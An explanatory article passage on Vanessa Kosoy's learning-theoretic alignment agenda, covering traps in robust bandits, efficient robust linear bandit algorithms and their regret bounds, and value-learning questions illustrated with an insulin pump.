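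The theorem also assumes that every episode starts from the same state, but a patient's brain damage persists from one episode to the next. A robust bandit allows outcomes to depend on history, but this does not eliminate traps. For every dose, the true hypothesis would have to allow the outcomes that occur after the patient has died. Even the best dose would then have the same worst-case value as a dose given to a dead patient, and because regret is measured against that value, a pump that killed the patient would incur zero regret.

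### Algorithms that finish in time

Neither the thesis nor the 2025 paper provides an efficient algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak's paper, from October 2026, gives the first efficient algorithm for a special case of robust linear bandits, in which the possible actions and the possible outcomes each form a ball (all points within some distance of a centre).

Their simpler algorithm repeats each action for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes. The average has an error of about 1/√n, which causes a loss of up to T/√n over T rounds. A block whose average contradicts what the agent believed may add a loss of as much as n, but there are only a few such blocks. For a million rounds, the best block length is 10,000, and each of the two losses is then about 10,000. The better algorithm checks after every round and ends a block as soon as the evidence is strong enough. This lowers the total loss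 to about √T, or 1,000 for each of the two losses, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for the general case. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list. A simplex naturally describes many problems, including the doctor's, where each of three symptoms is either present or absent. Here, finding the best action is hard even when the agent already knows the true hypothesis. In another example, planning is easy but learning is still hard. Particular problems may have extra structure that helps, and when the list of actions is short, an older algorithm is efficient and performs well.

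AI may shorten the wait for such results. Kosoy and Pathak proved the weaker bound mostly by themselves, and report that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, improved it to √T after they gave it their notes. One reader of Kosoy's agenda suggests that its open problems are exactly what automated researchers should work on. Another thinks such research is overrated compared with plans that rely on automation. Kosoy has begun to extend the approach to prediction. In "ambiguous online learning", a learner may give several answers at once, and succeeds if at least one is right and none was predictably wrong.

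### Whose values

All these theorems take the reward function as given. If a pump's reward is the average closeness of glucose to 120 mg/dL, an agent with low regret will learn to prefer Controller A despite its episodes of low glucose. A quantilizer can't correct a bad metric, but it limits the resulting damage.

Kosoy's proposed solution is Physicalist Superimitation, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls a hypothesised protocol for reliably learning a user's values and acting on them. It is not yet an algorithm with a proof, but the supporter who commented on the agenda guesses that, given enough time, some variant could become a provably aligned AI, under assumptions about human psychology.

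One difficulty is that different values can lead to the same behaviour. Kosoy had conjectured that, under certain conditions, a strategy essentially determines the goal it is optimal for. A reader raised the example of a computer that plays Go, whose best strategy would be the same if some strange position that never arises were worth −1.01 instead of −1. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated and suggested ways to repair it. The missing information could matter a great deal for the pump, because a patient who has never had a severe low has never shown how many hours of high glucose they would accept to avoid one.

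A formal account also has to specify who the user is. When a six-year-old wears an insulin pump, the parents operate it and a doctor chooses the settings, and they may disagree about how much risk of low blood sugar to accept for better glucose control.
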